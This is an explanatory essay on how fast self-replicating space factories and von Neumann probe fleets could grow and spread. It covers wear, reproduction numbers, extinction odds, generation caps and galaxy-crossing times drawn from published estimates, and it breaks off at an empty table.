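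In REPRO's growth phase β is 1 and u is about 1.3 per cent, so the machines must last more than 75 years on average. Freitas's paper gives 30 years as the usual maximum working life of an industrial factory and assumes 19 years for the balloons. If the whole seed had a 30-year life, it would shrink by about 2 per cent a year and never become a factory. Good repair would help, since δ includes only what repair can't save, but REPRO still needs machines that either last far longer than ordinary industrial plant or work several times faster than Freitas assumed.

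Wear also limits a site whose output is fixed. In one of Turyshev's examples, a settlement needs 30,000 tonnes of equipment. It starts with 3,000 tonnes, adds 1,000 tonnes a year and loses about 5 per cent of its stock annually. It would reach the target in 27 years without wear, but with wear its stock levels off at 19,900 tonnes, because by then the new equipment only replaces what wears out.

A site can gain total mass and still run short of essential equipment. Turyshev requires that, for each essential class of equipment, local production plus imports cover both wear and that class's share of the growth. For example, a site with 1,000 robot arms might lose 100 of them a year. If it can make steel frames for 500 new arms a year, but actuators (the motors that move the joints) for only 80, it will have 20 fewer working arms and 420 more spare frames each year, and may seem to be growing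 when measured in tonnes.

More steel can't fix a shortage of actuators, because an actuator also needs windings, magnets and bearings, and its controller needs chips. The site would have to move machines and power from making steel to making actuators, which it can do only if it can already make them. At another star, the essential part that the site makes most slowly sets the growth rate for everything else.

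### Faster estimates

Other estimates of industrial growth in space are much faster than REPRO's. The NASA study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath set a replication time of one year as a target that its lunar factory's equipment had to meet. At that rate, a seed that used all its output to copy itself would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. According to Freitas and Merkle, the study set the seed's mass at 100 tons partly because that seemed like an amount NASA could land.

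Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how this factory would grow. The seed is a disc on slabs of cast basalt. Paving robots melt more slabs around the edge, mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit outside them, and waste rock fills the pit's inner side so the factory can expand over it. Chemical processing, fabrication and assembly must all grow at the same relative rate. The factory stops growing at a set adult size. A 2024 conference abstract, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, describes a smaller seed of 10 tonnes that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself.

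Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose starting smaller still, with 7.7 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, including eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. This equipment can't copy itself, but it can make cruder, heavier machines out of poor alloys, and those machines can make better ones. Over about 20 years and six generations of machines, the lunar industry would advance from roughly eighteenth-century technology to modern technology. People on Earth would operate the robots at first. Earth would also supply the electronics at first, and the share made on the Moon would then rise to 90, 95, 99 and finally 100 per cent.

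In the slow version of the plan, a total of 12 tonnes landed from Earth grows into 156 tonnes of industry on the Moon. In the fast version, 41 tonnes grows into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with a doubling time of less than two years.

These results depend heavily on the speed of the printers. Metzger and colleagues assumed half a kilogram an hour, when commercial machines managed 0.10 to 0.15. They acknowledged that at commercial speeds a generation could take ten years, but thought casting could make up the difference. Turyshev recalculated the output of the first set of machines. At the assumed speed, with sunlight 70 per cent of the time, it would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. With slower printers, sunlight 40 per cent of the time and a fifth of the parts failing inspection, it would make 2.24 tonnes. A second-generation set weighs 2.5 times as much as the first, so building one would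 take nearly nine years instead of nine or ten months.

The most dramatic estimate comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who calculated how long it would take to dismantle the planet Mercury and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power mining and launching, the launched metal becomes more collectors, and the collectors beam power back to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

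- a third of the sunlight collected arrives at Mercury as useful power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet;
- turning the material into working collectors takes five years;
- half of the planet is suitable material.

In the calculation, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The collecting area doubles about 55 times, or roughly once every seven months. This is possible because sunlight is strong near Mercury and the collectors are thin, so in five years each square kilometre collects enough energy to lift the metal for several hundred more. But the calculation covers only the energy and the collectors. The excavators, refineries and launchers would have to multiply just as fast, and nobody has shown that they could.

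In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider industry on Earth after AI and robots have replaced nearly all human labour. They suppose that automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years, since large plants now take one to three years to build. If three quarters of the factories made more factories, their number would double about every two and a half years. They also estimate that a $100,000 robot doing the work of five employees would pay for itself in under six months.

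That second figure measures how quickly a robot earns back its price if wages stay at today's level, and that price covers motors and chips from a worldwide supply chain. A robot alone on a moon would need much longer than six months to make another robot. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite fruit flies as evidence that faster growth is physically possible, because they can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. However, fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made.

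| Estimate | Starting point | Doubling time | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, REPRO | 443-tonne seed | 52 years | Machines that hardly wear out |
| Freitas and Gilbreath, lunar factory | 100-ton seed | about 1 year | Equipment that meets the target |
| Metzger and colleagues, fast version | 7.7 tonnes of equipment | under 2 years | Electronics from Earth at first, and fast printers |
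| Armstrong and Sandberg, Mercury | 1 km² of solar panels | about 7 months | Mining machinery that keeps pace with the power supply |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | Industry on Earth | about 2.5 years | Robots that can do almost any human job |

The longest of these doubling times is nearly a hundred times the shortest. REPRO is closest to a real probe because it has no suppliers and has to make everything from one moon and one planet. The rare elements it requires probably make it slower than it needs to be, and its tiny allowance for wear makes it look more viable than it is. A few years to a few decades seems a reasonable guess for a probe's doubling time, but nobody has ever measured one.

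### What ends the exponential phase

Because growth is exponential, a thousand times more ore than expected at a site would allow only ten more doublings before the ore ran out. Those doublings would take about 520 years at REPRO's rate and about ten years at the NASA factory's.

Building each REPRO probe takes about 60 billion tonnes of ore, mainly to obtain molybdenum. Freitas estimated that the moon could supply enough for about 40,000 probes. He also suggested that a factory left to grow for 1,500 years could then use up the whole moon in 33 years, but by his own ratios it would exhaust the moon roughly a century before it reached that size. A factory made of more common elements could grow larger, but it would still eventually run short of some material. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that covering 2 per cent of the Earth's oceans with today's solar panels would take 20 billion tons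 of copper, about three times all known and estimated deposits. Miners would then have to turn to poorer rock, which takes more energy per tonne of metal.

The finished REPRO factory needs about 4,500 megawatts. If its power use rose in proportion to its mass, a factory that grew for 1,000 years would need about 3.5 million megawatts, roughly as much electricity as the world uses now. A fusion-powered factory next to a gas giant would have plenty of fuel for that, but a solar-powered one would have to cover more and more ground with panels.

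Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which in space can escape only as radiation. Spread over a moon 100 km across, 3.5 million megawatts is about 110 watts per square metre, a little over twice the strength of sunlight at Jupiter. The moon could easily radiate that much, but after another 250 years of growth its surface would have to be hotter than 200°C to shed the heat. Waste heat would also limit industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm it by about 25°C.

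Heat is a much bigger problem for the Mercury scheme. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a concern, but launching the material seems likely to produce too much heat by itself. Lifting all of Mercury's material away takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the launchers also released a tenth of that amount as waste heat, mostly in the last four years, a rough calculation puts the surface at around 4,000°C, hot enough to boil iron. Keeping the surface down to 700°C would stretch those four years to more than a thousand, unless the launched material carried the heat away or enormous radiators removed it. The 31-year estimate is therefore probably much too short, even if the rest of the calculation is right.

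Transport also slows growth because, as nearby ore runs out, a growing share of the machinery has to haul rock instead of making more machinery. To build one probe, REPRO's miners dig a pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 km in radius, and its vehicles haul nearly eight tonnes of ore, waste and products every second over an average of 15 km. About 25 such pits would cover the whole moon. NASA's circular factory has a similar difficulty because all its ore comes in over the edge, and quadrupling the disc's area only doubles the length of its edge.

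At some point, starting a new factory beside fresh ore takes fewer resources than enlarging the old one. Metzger and colleagues plan for this by having the lunar industry send 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt as a seed. They estimate that getting it to Ceres, the largest asteroid, would take about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, all made on the Moon.

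## Why a replicating fleet has no fixed size

When a factory sends a seed to a second site, as Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry would, the fleet gains a site without another launch from home. A von Neumann probe does the same between stars. A fleet can keep growing this way only if its machines average more than one successful copy each.

### Four kinds of fleet

In a simple supplied fleet, each craft works until it breaks down. If the shipyards launch b craft a year and a craft lasts L years on average, the fleet levels off at b × L craft, because craft then fail as often as new ones are launched. One launch every ten years and a working life of 1,000 years give a fleet of 100. To keep 200 craft working, the shipyards would have to double either the launch rate or the working life. If they stop launching, the fleet shrinks to nothing over a few thousand years.

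A self-repairing fleet takes fuel and spare parts from the sites it visits. Its craft may last much longer, but the fleet can never have more craft than its makers launched. Bjørk (2007) simulated a similar fleet in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*. Eight host probes, each carrying eight smaller ones, crossed the galaxy at 0.1c. The small probes flew past the stars of one region, then returned to their host for maintenance before it moved on. This fleet took 292 million years to explore about 4 per cent of the galaxy. With 200 hosts, the same job took 15 million years.

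Bjørk assumed that no probe ever fails, and admitted that this was very unlikely. Even if the 72 craft in the smaller fleet lasted a million years each on average, which would be remarkable, the last would probably fail after about five million years, with nearly all of the work still to do.

A factory fleet lands seeds that grow into industries, but those industries can't launch new probes. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, calls such sites "end nodes" and sites that do launch probes "branch nodes". A hundred seeds like the one in Freitas's REPRO design would weigh 44,300 tonnes in total and grow into about 35 million tonnes of machinery. That is about 790 times the mass sent, which might satisfy makers who only want metal from a few nearby systems, but the number of sites would stay at a hundred.

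A factory that can copy itself may well be unable to launch a probe, because a starship requires a lot of extra material. By Freitas's figures, the ship that REPRO's factory builds has 560,000 tonnes of structure, more than the factory itself, and also needs 10.1 million tonnes of fusion fuel.

A replicating fleet grows an industry at each site and launches new probes from it.

| Fleet | What it does at a site | What limits its size | If the makers stop launching |
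|---|---|---|---|
| Simple supplied | Works with what it brought | Home budget and craft lifetime | It disappears |
| Self-repairing | Refuels and replaces worn parts | Number launched, less failures | It shrinks slowly |
| Factory | Grows an industry | Number of sites reached from home | Old sites carry on, with no new ones |
| Replicating | Grows an industry and launches more probes | Reachable matter, if enough copies succeed | It can keep growing |

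### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of copies one machine makes that reach a site and can copy themselves. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* defines it as the average number of new cases arising from one infected person when everybody else is still susceptible. For a probe, R is the number of copies a site launches, times the share that arrive, times the share of those that build a factory able to launch more. A copy that arrives and mines but never launches another copy adds nothing to R.

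In the basic version of REPRO, a factory lasts 1,000 years and has time to build only one starship, so R can't be greater than 1 even if nothing fails. Freitas wanted his repair robots to give a reliability of 99.9 per cent in flight and 99.99 per cent for the rest of the cycle. With no other sources of failure, R would be 0.9989, and a line of such probes would end after about 900 machines on average.

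If the factory lasts 5,000 years and launches nine starships, R is greater than 1 as long as more than one in nine succeeds. A fleet that lost 80 per cent of its probes would have an R of 1.8 and would grow, even though its probes would be far less reliable than the nearly perfect ones that die out. Launching more probes raises R much more than eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of failures.

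The total size of a fleet with R below 1 follows from a short calculation. Let N₀ be the number of machines the makers launch, and T the average number that ever exist, including those. Every machine other than the first N₀ is a copy of some earlier machine, and T machines make R × T copies. So:

T = N₀ + RT, which gives T = N₀ / (1 − R)

With R at 0.5, 100 machines lead to 200 in all. At 0.9 they lead to 1,000, and at 0.99 to 10,000. (These are totals over the whole history of the fleet, and many of the machines would have failed before the last ones were built.)

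If the makers keep launching b craft a year, and each craft or copy lasts L years, the fleet levels off at bL / (1 − R). Copying below the threshold therefore multiplies whatever the makers supply. At an R of 0.9, the fleet of 100 craft in the earlier example grows to 1,000. But the fleet still shrinks to nothing if the makers stop launching craft, and halving their budget halves its size.

When R is above 1, each generation is on average larger than the one before. The total across generations, N₀ + N₀R + N₀R² + …, grows without limit, so the process itself sets no maximum. Ellery states the condition in terms of rates, saying that expansion continues as long as replication outpaces failure. This is equivalent because a machine that makes r successful copies a year for L years makes rL copies in all, so R = rL, which is greater than 1 only when r is greater than the failure rate, 1/L.

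The threshold is easy to overlook when each probe makes only a few copies. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, proposes that a civilization send one probe to each of about 10,000 nearby stars, and that each successful probe build two or three more from local materials. That is well above the threshold unless most of the new probes fail or can't copy, though Ivliev places it "well below" full self-replication and calls it bounded growth.

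If the probes couldn't copy themselves, the fleet would never exceed 40,000. Ivliev expects between a million and a billion probes, which would take six to sixteen generations if each probe made two copies. He also assumes that the makers can shut down any probe they choose. That may be possible, but it is a separate safeguard, and without it the fleet would keep growing.

Matter eventually runs out. Ellery recounts an argument by Sagan and Newman that replicating probes would number about 10⁴⁷ after 150 generations, or slightly more than double with each generation. Even if each weighed a gram, together they would outweigh all the stars in the galaxy hundreds of times. Long before then, copies would arrive at sites that other machines had already used, and R would fall. The definition of R for a disease includes the same condition, because an epidemic slows once most people have had the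 infection.

A fleet that starts with one probe and doubles each generation would have a probe for each of the galaxy's roughly 400 billion stars after 39 generations. With an R of 1.1, it would take about 280 generations. Travel to distant stars would make both take longer, but a fleet only slightly above the threshold has essentially the same size limit as one far above it.

### Lines that die out by chance

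R is an average, and a new line of probes starts with very few machines, so early losses can end the line even when R is high. A line that starts with one probe ends if that probe crashes before copying itself.

A common first assumption is that the number of successful copies per machine follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent chance events. At an R of 1.1, a machine then has a 33 per cent chance of leaving no successful copy at all. To find the chance q that a line eventually dies out, note that a line dies out only if the lines of all its first machine's copies do. For k copies, the chance of that is qᵏ. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives:

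q = e^(R(q − 1))

When R is above 1, the smaller solution applies. At an R of 1.1 it is 0.82, so a single line dies out about 82 per cent of the time. If the makers start 100 independent lines, the chance that they all die out is that probability raised to the power of 100, or about four in a billion.

| R | Chance that one line dies out | Chance that 100 lines all die out | Average total from 100 machines |
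|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1.01 | 98% | 14% | no ceiling |
| 1.1 | 82% | 4 in a billion | no ceiling |
| 1.5 | 42% | practically zero | no ceiling |
| 2 | 20% | practically zero | no ceiling |

These figures depend on how the copies are distributed as well as on their average number. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* uses a simpler formula for the chance of extinction, 1/Rⁿ for n starting cases, which allows for more variation from case to case. At an R of 1.1, this formula gives one line a 91 per cent chance of extinction.

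The number of successful copies per probe might vary even more. If nine probes in ten fail completely and the tenth builds a factory that launches eleven successful copies, R is still 1.1. But a single line then dies out 98 per cent of the time, and the chance of losing all 100 is 14 per cent. This all-or-nothing pattern seems more realistic for a machine that must build a large factory before it can launch anything.

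It is also optimistic to assume that the lines fail independently. A hundred probes built to the same plans would share any design flaw, such as a bearing alloy that cracks after 300 years. With such a flaw, the fleet's risk of dying out would be closer to that of one line than to that of a hundred independent lines.

Makers who wanted to keep a fleet safely below the threshold would have trouble telling which side it was on. If the number of copies per machine follows a Poisson distribution, distinguishing an R of 0.99 from an R of 1.01 means counting the successful copies made by about 10,000 machines. The two fleets would look the same for the first few generations, even though the first would eventually die out and the second might not.

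### Whether R can stay above 1

Nobody knows what R would be for a real probe. It is zero for every machine that exists today. Arguments about its future value concern wear, missing materials and copying errors.

In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026), who has worked in industrial process engineering, argues that probes may never copy themselves faster than they break down. His examples are more ordinary than chips. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which manufacturers make in other furnaces. Nearly all electrical wire is insulated with plastic made from petrochemicals, which come from the remains of living things. Glass, ceramic and mica insulation exist, but they are heavy and brittle, and coating thin wire with them takes different machinery. If a probe can't make one of these items, its line can keep copying only until its stock of that item runs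 out.

Marinko also notes that engineers have only about 50 years of experience with machines in deep space, mostly from the Voyager probes, but he expects an interstellar voyage to take tens of thousands of years. Over such periods, radiation damages metal, solder joints slowly change, and clean surfaces weld themselves together in vacuum. His voyage time is too long for these designs, which would reach a neighbouring star in about 50 years at 0.1c. But a probe that arrives in good condition must then run a factory for centuries, so ageing remains a serious problem. Marinko reasonably asks for a complete process flowsheet for even one simple metal part made without supplies from Earth.

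Kowald, who works on ageing, compares a probe to a cell's ribosomes in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016). Ribosomes make all of the cell's proteins, including those for new ribosomes, so a badly made ribosome makes worse ones. The error rate settles at a steady level if accuracy is above a certain threshold, but below it each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins.

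In Kowald's simple model, each probe performs 5 per cent worse than its parent, and a probe can no longer copy itself once performance falls to a tenth of the original. Since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1, copying stops after about 45 generations. It also slows with each generation, because a worse factory takes longer to build a probe. With stars five light-years apart, the fleet would never get more than 225 light-years from its starting point.

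That is tiny compared with the galaxy, but it still includes many stars to mine. Barlow counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years, which implies about 170,000 within 225 light-years. A fleet with built-in decay could therefore grow very large before it failed. Its final size would depend on the rate of decay, which its makers might not know in advance.

Kowald chose the 5 per cent loss as an illustration and accepts that engineers could in principle avoid it. He argues that they wouldn't bother, because stricter quality control needs more equipment and time, and the makers, who might live a few thousand years at most, would care little about distant stars. This is plausible for one civilization that wants scientific reports, but much less plausible as a rule for every possible maker.

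The loss may also be fairly easy to prevent. Ellery proposes error-correcting codes for the instructions and precise calibration for the machinery. A given atom emits light at the same wavelength at every star, so a factory could calibrate its gauges against that light instead of its parent's worn parts. In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, Ashworth (2022) likewise rejects the claim that such machines must fail after a certain number of generations, and concludes that they could spread freely across the galaxy if initial conditions were favourable.

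Nothing in physics requires R to stay below 1, and living things show that copying can continue for billions of years. The doubts about engineering are good reasons to expect the first designs to fail, but they don't show that all later ones would.

### How Valdes and Freitas compared the two strategies

In a 1980 paper, Valdes and Freitas asked whether a supplied or a replicating fleet would explore more stars in a given time. Their paper is still the standard comparison of the two. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, cites it as the practical argument for self-replicating probes.

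Valdes and Freitas modeled a supplied fleet and a replicating one. In the supplied fleet, the makers finish one simple probe every ten years. Each probe visits its own group of n stars in turn, and the makers assign the nearest groups first. In the replicating fleet, the makers spend 100 years building a single probe and send it to the nearest target. The probe copies itself on REPRO's schedule, and each further copy takes another 500 years. Each probe makes m copies, the copies do the same, and the process stops after G generations. A replicating probe explores only the star where it lands, and its reports return home through its chain of ancestors. For each size of search, Valdes and Freitas chose the values of m and G that would finish the search soonest without building surplus probes.

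All the probes travel at 0.1c and take a year to explore a system. Only one star in ten counts as a target, because the search is for habitable systems. That puts the targets about 13 light-years apart, so a typical hop takes about 130 years.

Simple probes that visit one star each did better than replicating probes in searches of fewer than about 1,000 stars, within about 100 light-years. At one launch every ten years, sending probes to 1,000 stars takes roughly 10,000 years. Replicating probes spend much of that time building their first few factories and catch up only later.

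Simple probes do better in longer searches if they keep moving. A probe that visits 1,000 stars works for about 130,000 years, so by the b × L rule the fleet would eventually have some 13,000 working craft. Valdes and Freitas compare a probe that never stops to an immortal one, or to a "minimally reproducing" probe with m equal to 1, which only replaces itself. Even with such probes, the fleet gains only one craft every ten years, whatever its size. Beyond about a million stars and 1,000 light-years, replicating probes did better than every supplied design, including the immortal one.

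The main findings changed little when Valdes and Freitas varied the inputs. Speeds from 0.01c to 0.5c made little difference to the comparison. Replicating probes still overtook single-visit ones at around 100 light-years when simple probes took anywhere from one to 100 years to build. Cutting the copying time from 500 years to 50 increased the number of stars explored by a factor of ten to a hundred, but didn't alter the conclusions.

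The model makes a large simplification by assuming that every copy arrives and works, which makes R equal to m. With m at 4, the replicating fleet would stop growing if three quarters of its probes failed, and it would lose all of its advantage over long distances. Failures would also hurt the supplied fleet, especially probes that must visit 1,000 stars in a row, but the makers could send replacements.

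A mine has to stay where the ore is, so the fair comparison is with simple probes that go to one star each. The crossover is therefore probably nearer 1,000 targets than a million.

### What the makers pay for

Valdes and Freitas also compared costs. Let q be the cost of a simple probe that explores n stars, and Q the cost of the first replicating probe. The simple fleet costs q/n per star. The replicating fleet costs Q/N per star, where N is the number of stars it explores in all, because the makers buy only one probe. The replicating fleet is cheaper when:

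N > Qn / q

Freitas put the cost of a Daedalus craft at about a trillion dollars and that of REPRO at about a hundred trillion, so Q/q is 100. If each simple probe visits one star, the replicating fleet is cheaper beyond 100 stars. Valdes and Freitas took 1,000 as a reasonable upper limit for the ratio, which raises the crossover to 1,000 stars. If each simple probe visits ten stars, the two crossovers are 1,000 and 10,000 stars.

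A hundred trillion dollars was roughly nine times the world's output in 1980, and about a hundred thousand times what Tipler allowed for one of his probes. So the ratio Q/q is very uncertain, and none of these estimates includes the cost of developing a machine that can copy itself. But if R is above 1, an error in Q changes only how large the fleet must be before replication is cheaper. Even if Q/q were a million, replication would be cheaper for a large enough fleet.

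Freitas noticed that the makers might not have to build even one starship themselves. They could land a seed on one of Jupiter's moons and let it build the first ship there. They would have to make only 443 tonnes of equipment instead of a ship weighing 10.7 million tonnes, and they would fully test the factory before anything left the solar system. But they would have to wait about a thousand years and give up part of the moon.

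Ellery describes later generations of probes as economically free to the civilization that sent the first one, since the initial cost is spread over all of them. This is correct for construction. The civilization would still have to pay for radio dishes to hear from the fleet, and much more to bring anything home, but the fleet can grow without either expense.

In a supplied fleet, every extra probe adds one craft, whenever the makers launch it. For a replicating fleet, Valdes and Freitas found that launching Z probes at the start instead of one improves the result by at most a factor of Z, and usually by less. Extra launches of replicating probes mainly reduce the risk of early extinction. Once a line has 50 machines, even at an R of only 1.1, its chance of dying out is less than one in ten thousand, and further launches from home hardly matter.

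For the same reason, cutting the budget does not stop a replicating fleet above the threshold, which keeps growing without further launches. With the other three kinds, a government or company can stop launching, and no new sites will appear after the last craft arrives. Makers who want to be able to stop a replicating fleet have to design a way to do so into the probes before launch.

Barlow's scheme deliberately restores the dependence on Earth that replication had removed. Every 100 years, the probes at the nearest stars would ask Earth for permission to continue. If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would send an order through the network to build no more probes. The scheme works only as long as the probes follow this rule.

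### A replicating fleet of fixed size

A fleet can copy itself and still have a maximum size. If every probe makes m copies and the process stops after G generations, there is one probe at first, then m, then m², and so on up to mᴳ. Call the sum S. Multiplying S by m gives the same terms moved up by one place, so subtracting S from mS leaves mᴳ⁺¹ − 1. Therefore:

S = (mᴳ⁺¹ − 1) / (m − 1)

If each probe makes ten copies, the family has at most 1,111,111 probes after six generations of copies. If each makes two, the family takes 19 generations to reach about the same size. When m is 1, the formula doesn't apply, and the total is G + 1. Failures reduce these totals. If half the probes in the ten-copy family failed, R would be 5, and putting 5 in place of m gives an average total of about 19,500.

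R can be well above 1 in such a family because growth ends before the matter runs out. Valdes and Freitas's replicating fleet is a capped family, since they fixed their probes' m and G for each search. Their results therefore don't require endless copying, and a capped fleet can still do better than any supplied fleet.

Barlow suggests limiting the number of probes that can copy themselves, as well as the number of generations. After the first million or so systems, each branch node would send out about ten full probes and then a much larger number of reduced ones, which carry exploring robots but no assembler. The reduced probes would report what they found and eventually run out of fuel. Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000. This scheme suits mining less well than exploration, because a reduced probe can find ore but can't build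 an industry to extract it.

A capped family is sensitive to counting errors. One extra generation would turn 1.1 million probes into 11.1 million. If a probe in the last generation wrongly reset its counter to zero, it would start a new family as large as the first. If each family produced more than one new family on average, the fleet would again have no fixed size. With about a million probes in each family, this would happen if each probe had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of resetting its counter.

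## How a replicating fleet spreads, and what the empty sky says about it

A replicating fleet can double with every generation only while there are unused stars nearby. In theory, 39 doublings would produce a probe for every star in the galaxy. But if each generation settles 10 light-years further out than the last, the fleet will by then have spread only 390 light-years from home, and Barlow's star count implies that roughly 900,000 stars lie within that distance.

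### From doubling to a moving front

The number of stars within reach rises with the cube of the distance. If each generation of probes travels 10 light-years farther out, about 15g³ stars are within reach after g generations. A fleet that doubles each generation has 2ᵍ probes by then, so the probes outnumber the stars after 16 generations, or after three if the fleet grows tenfold each time.

From then on, a probe deep inside the occupied region has no unused star nearby, so its R (the average number of successful copies per machine) is close to zero. Only probes near the outer edge can still find new sites. Making more copies there hardly helps, because the extra probes reach stars that others have already taken. Barlow points out that each site on the edge needs to send out fewer probes as the occupied sphere grows and its surface becomes flatter.

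The speed of the front depends on the length of a hop between stars, d, the cruise speed, v, and the build time, T. One generation takes d/v years to fly and T years to build, and it moves the front outward by d. The front speed, u, is therefore:

u = d / (d/v + T)

If probes travel 10 light-years per hop at 0.1c and take 1,000 years to build copies, each generation takes 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 years. The fleet's front advances at 10/1,100 c, or about 0.009c, and crosses 100,000 light-years in 11 million years.

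Doubling the cruise speed saves only 50 of those 1,100 years. Even if the flights took no time, the front would move at just 0.01c, because the probes spend most of their time building. Halving the build time speeds up the front much more. Doubling the length of the hops has exactly the same effect, because the fleet then stops to build half as often.

| Hop | Cruise speed | Build time | Front speed | Time to cross the galaxy |
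|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 0.1c | 1,000 years | 0.0091c | 11 million years |
| 10 light-years | 0.2c | 1,000 years | 0.0095c | 10.5 million years |
| 10 light-years | 0.1c | 500 years | 0.017c | 6 million years |
| 20 light-years | 0.1c | 1,000 years | 0.017c | 6 million years |
| 10 light-years | 0.1c | 100 years | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 100 light-years (Barlow) | 0.01c | 1,000 years | 0.0091c | 11 million years |

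Barlow's probes are ten times slower than those in the first row, but their front moves at the same speed because their hops are ten times longer. In his scheme, flight takes 10,000 of every 11,000 years, so a faster engine would speed up the front a great deal. He sets the longest hop at the distance a probe has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Longer hops would also speed up the front, but fewer probes would survive them, which would lower R.

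The formula assumes that every hop points straight outward and succeeds at the first attempt, so a real front would move somewhat more slowly. Each doubling of the number of stars the fleet holds would also take longer than the last. At 0.009c, doubling takes about 14,000 years when the fleet has spread 500 light-years from home and about 460,000 years when it has spread 10,000. This is partly because the galaxy's disc is only about 1,000 light-years thick, so at the larger distance the front can spread only sideways.

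### Published crossing times

The best-known early estimate, from Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), is for people rather than machines. Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and colonies there that then send out expeditions of their own. Travelling at 0.1c with no pauses, the colonists would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. The time would roughly double if they waited about as long between voyages as each voyage took.

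*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years for self-copying probes to cross the galaxy. By the front formula, the lower figure requires a front speed of 0.025c, which probes would reach by making 10-light-year hops at 0.1c and spending 300 years building at each stop. The upper figure is Tipler's and assumes rockets like those of his own day, travelling at 0.0003c. At that speed, the crossing takes a little over 300 million years even if building takes no time.

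Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes that could use slingshots, speeding up as they swung past stars by taking a little energy from each star's motion around the galaxy. The simulation had 200,000 stars in a box, and the probes' engines could reach 0.00003c, roughly the speed of Voyager. A single non-replicating probe needed about ten billion years to visit every star with engines alone, and about 100 million with slingshots. A replicating fleet needed five to ten million years with engines alone, and about one million with slingshots.

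Nicholson and Forgan extrapolated to the whole galaxy and estimated about 100 million years with engines alone and 10 million with slingshots. The first figure can't be right, because at 0.00003c a probe covers only 3,000 light-years in 100 million years and would need more than three billion years to cross the galaxy. The slingshot figure is just possible, since repeated slingshots bring the probes up to about 0.01c. However, copying takes no time in the simulation, because the probes gather material from the thin gas between the stars as they travel. A probe that mines has to stop, so it loses the speed it has gained.

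The simulated fleets also took a long time to reach the last few stars. Each probe reserved its next target, and every other probe then avoided that star, even if it was closer. Visiting the last 1 per cent of stars nearly tripled the time the slingshot fleet needed. This delay would matter to explorers who want a complete survey, but a mining fleet could skip those stars.

A fleet that spreads without any plan takes longer still. The radio astronomer Frank Drake (1985) describes a model by William Newman and Carl Sagan in which settlement spreads through a galaxy much as a gas diffuses through air. Armstrong and Sandberg, citing the same work, give 50 million to one billion years for settling the galaxy's disc. Even a billion years is only about a tenth of the galaxy's age, and probes that look for unused stars would spread faster than settlers who wander.

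### Could copying use up the galaxy?

In 1983, Sagan and Newman replied to Tipler that unchecked copying would turn the galaxy's entire mass into probes within about two million years. According to Wiley, they concluded that no wise and cautious civilization would build such machines.

The calculation behind their warning assumes that the number of probes keeps multiplying for about 150 generations. But if each hop is 10 light-years, the probes get only 1,500 light-years from home in that many generations, no matter how many copies each one makes. That region contains tens of millions of the galaxy's 400 billion stars. Probes starting at one edge of the galaxy would have to average nearly 700 light-years per hop to cross it in 150 generations.

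Two million years is also too short at the speeds above. A front moving at 0.009c would have travelled 18,000 light-years by then and covered at most an eighth of the galaxy's disc. To cross the whole disc in that time, it would have to move at 0.05c, so each probe would have to build the next within about 100 years of landing. A very fast factory might manage this, but the exponential calculation doesn't show that it could.

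Reaching a star is also much easier than using up its mass. Nearly all the ordinary matter in a planetary system is in the star, and nearly all of that is hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for machines. Pulling the Sun apart would take as much energy as it gives off in tens of millions of years. Probes might dismantle it faster by fusing some of the hydrogen they removed, though nobody has worked out how a machine would do this.

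Sagan and Newman's figure of two million years is therefore probably too low, but the travel limit only delays the danger they saw in unchecked copying. A fleet that needs 11 million years to reach every star, and much longer to consume what it finds there, would still finish early in the galaxy's remaining life. Wiley replies that good engineering would prevent unchecked copying.

### Reaching other galaxies

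When hops are very long, the build time hardly matters and the front moves at nearly the speed of the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an extreme case, in which a civilization collects sunlight with the swarm built from Mercury, then launches probes from one star directly at every galaxy it can reach. Hopping from galaxy to galaxy would take longer, and the expansion of the universe would carry more galaxies out of reach in the meantime.

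Fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, would accelerate the probes, so the probes would need fuel only to slow down. Each probe delivers a 30-gram replicator. On arrival, the replicator copies itself, builds its own swarm of collectors and sends probes to all the stars of its new galaxy at almost the same time. The probes reach nearly every star in two or three generations.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Mass of one probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time on the Sun's output |
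|---|---|---|---|---|---|
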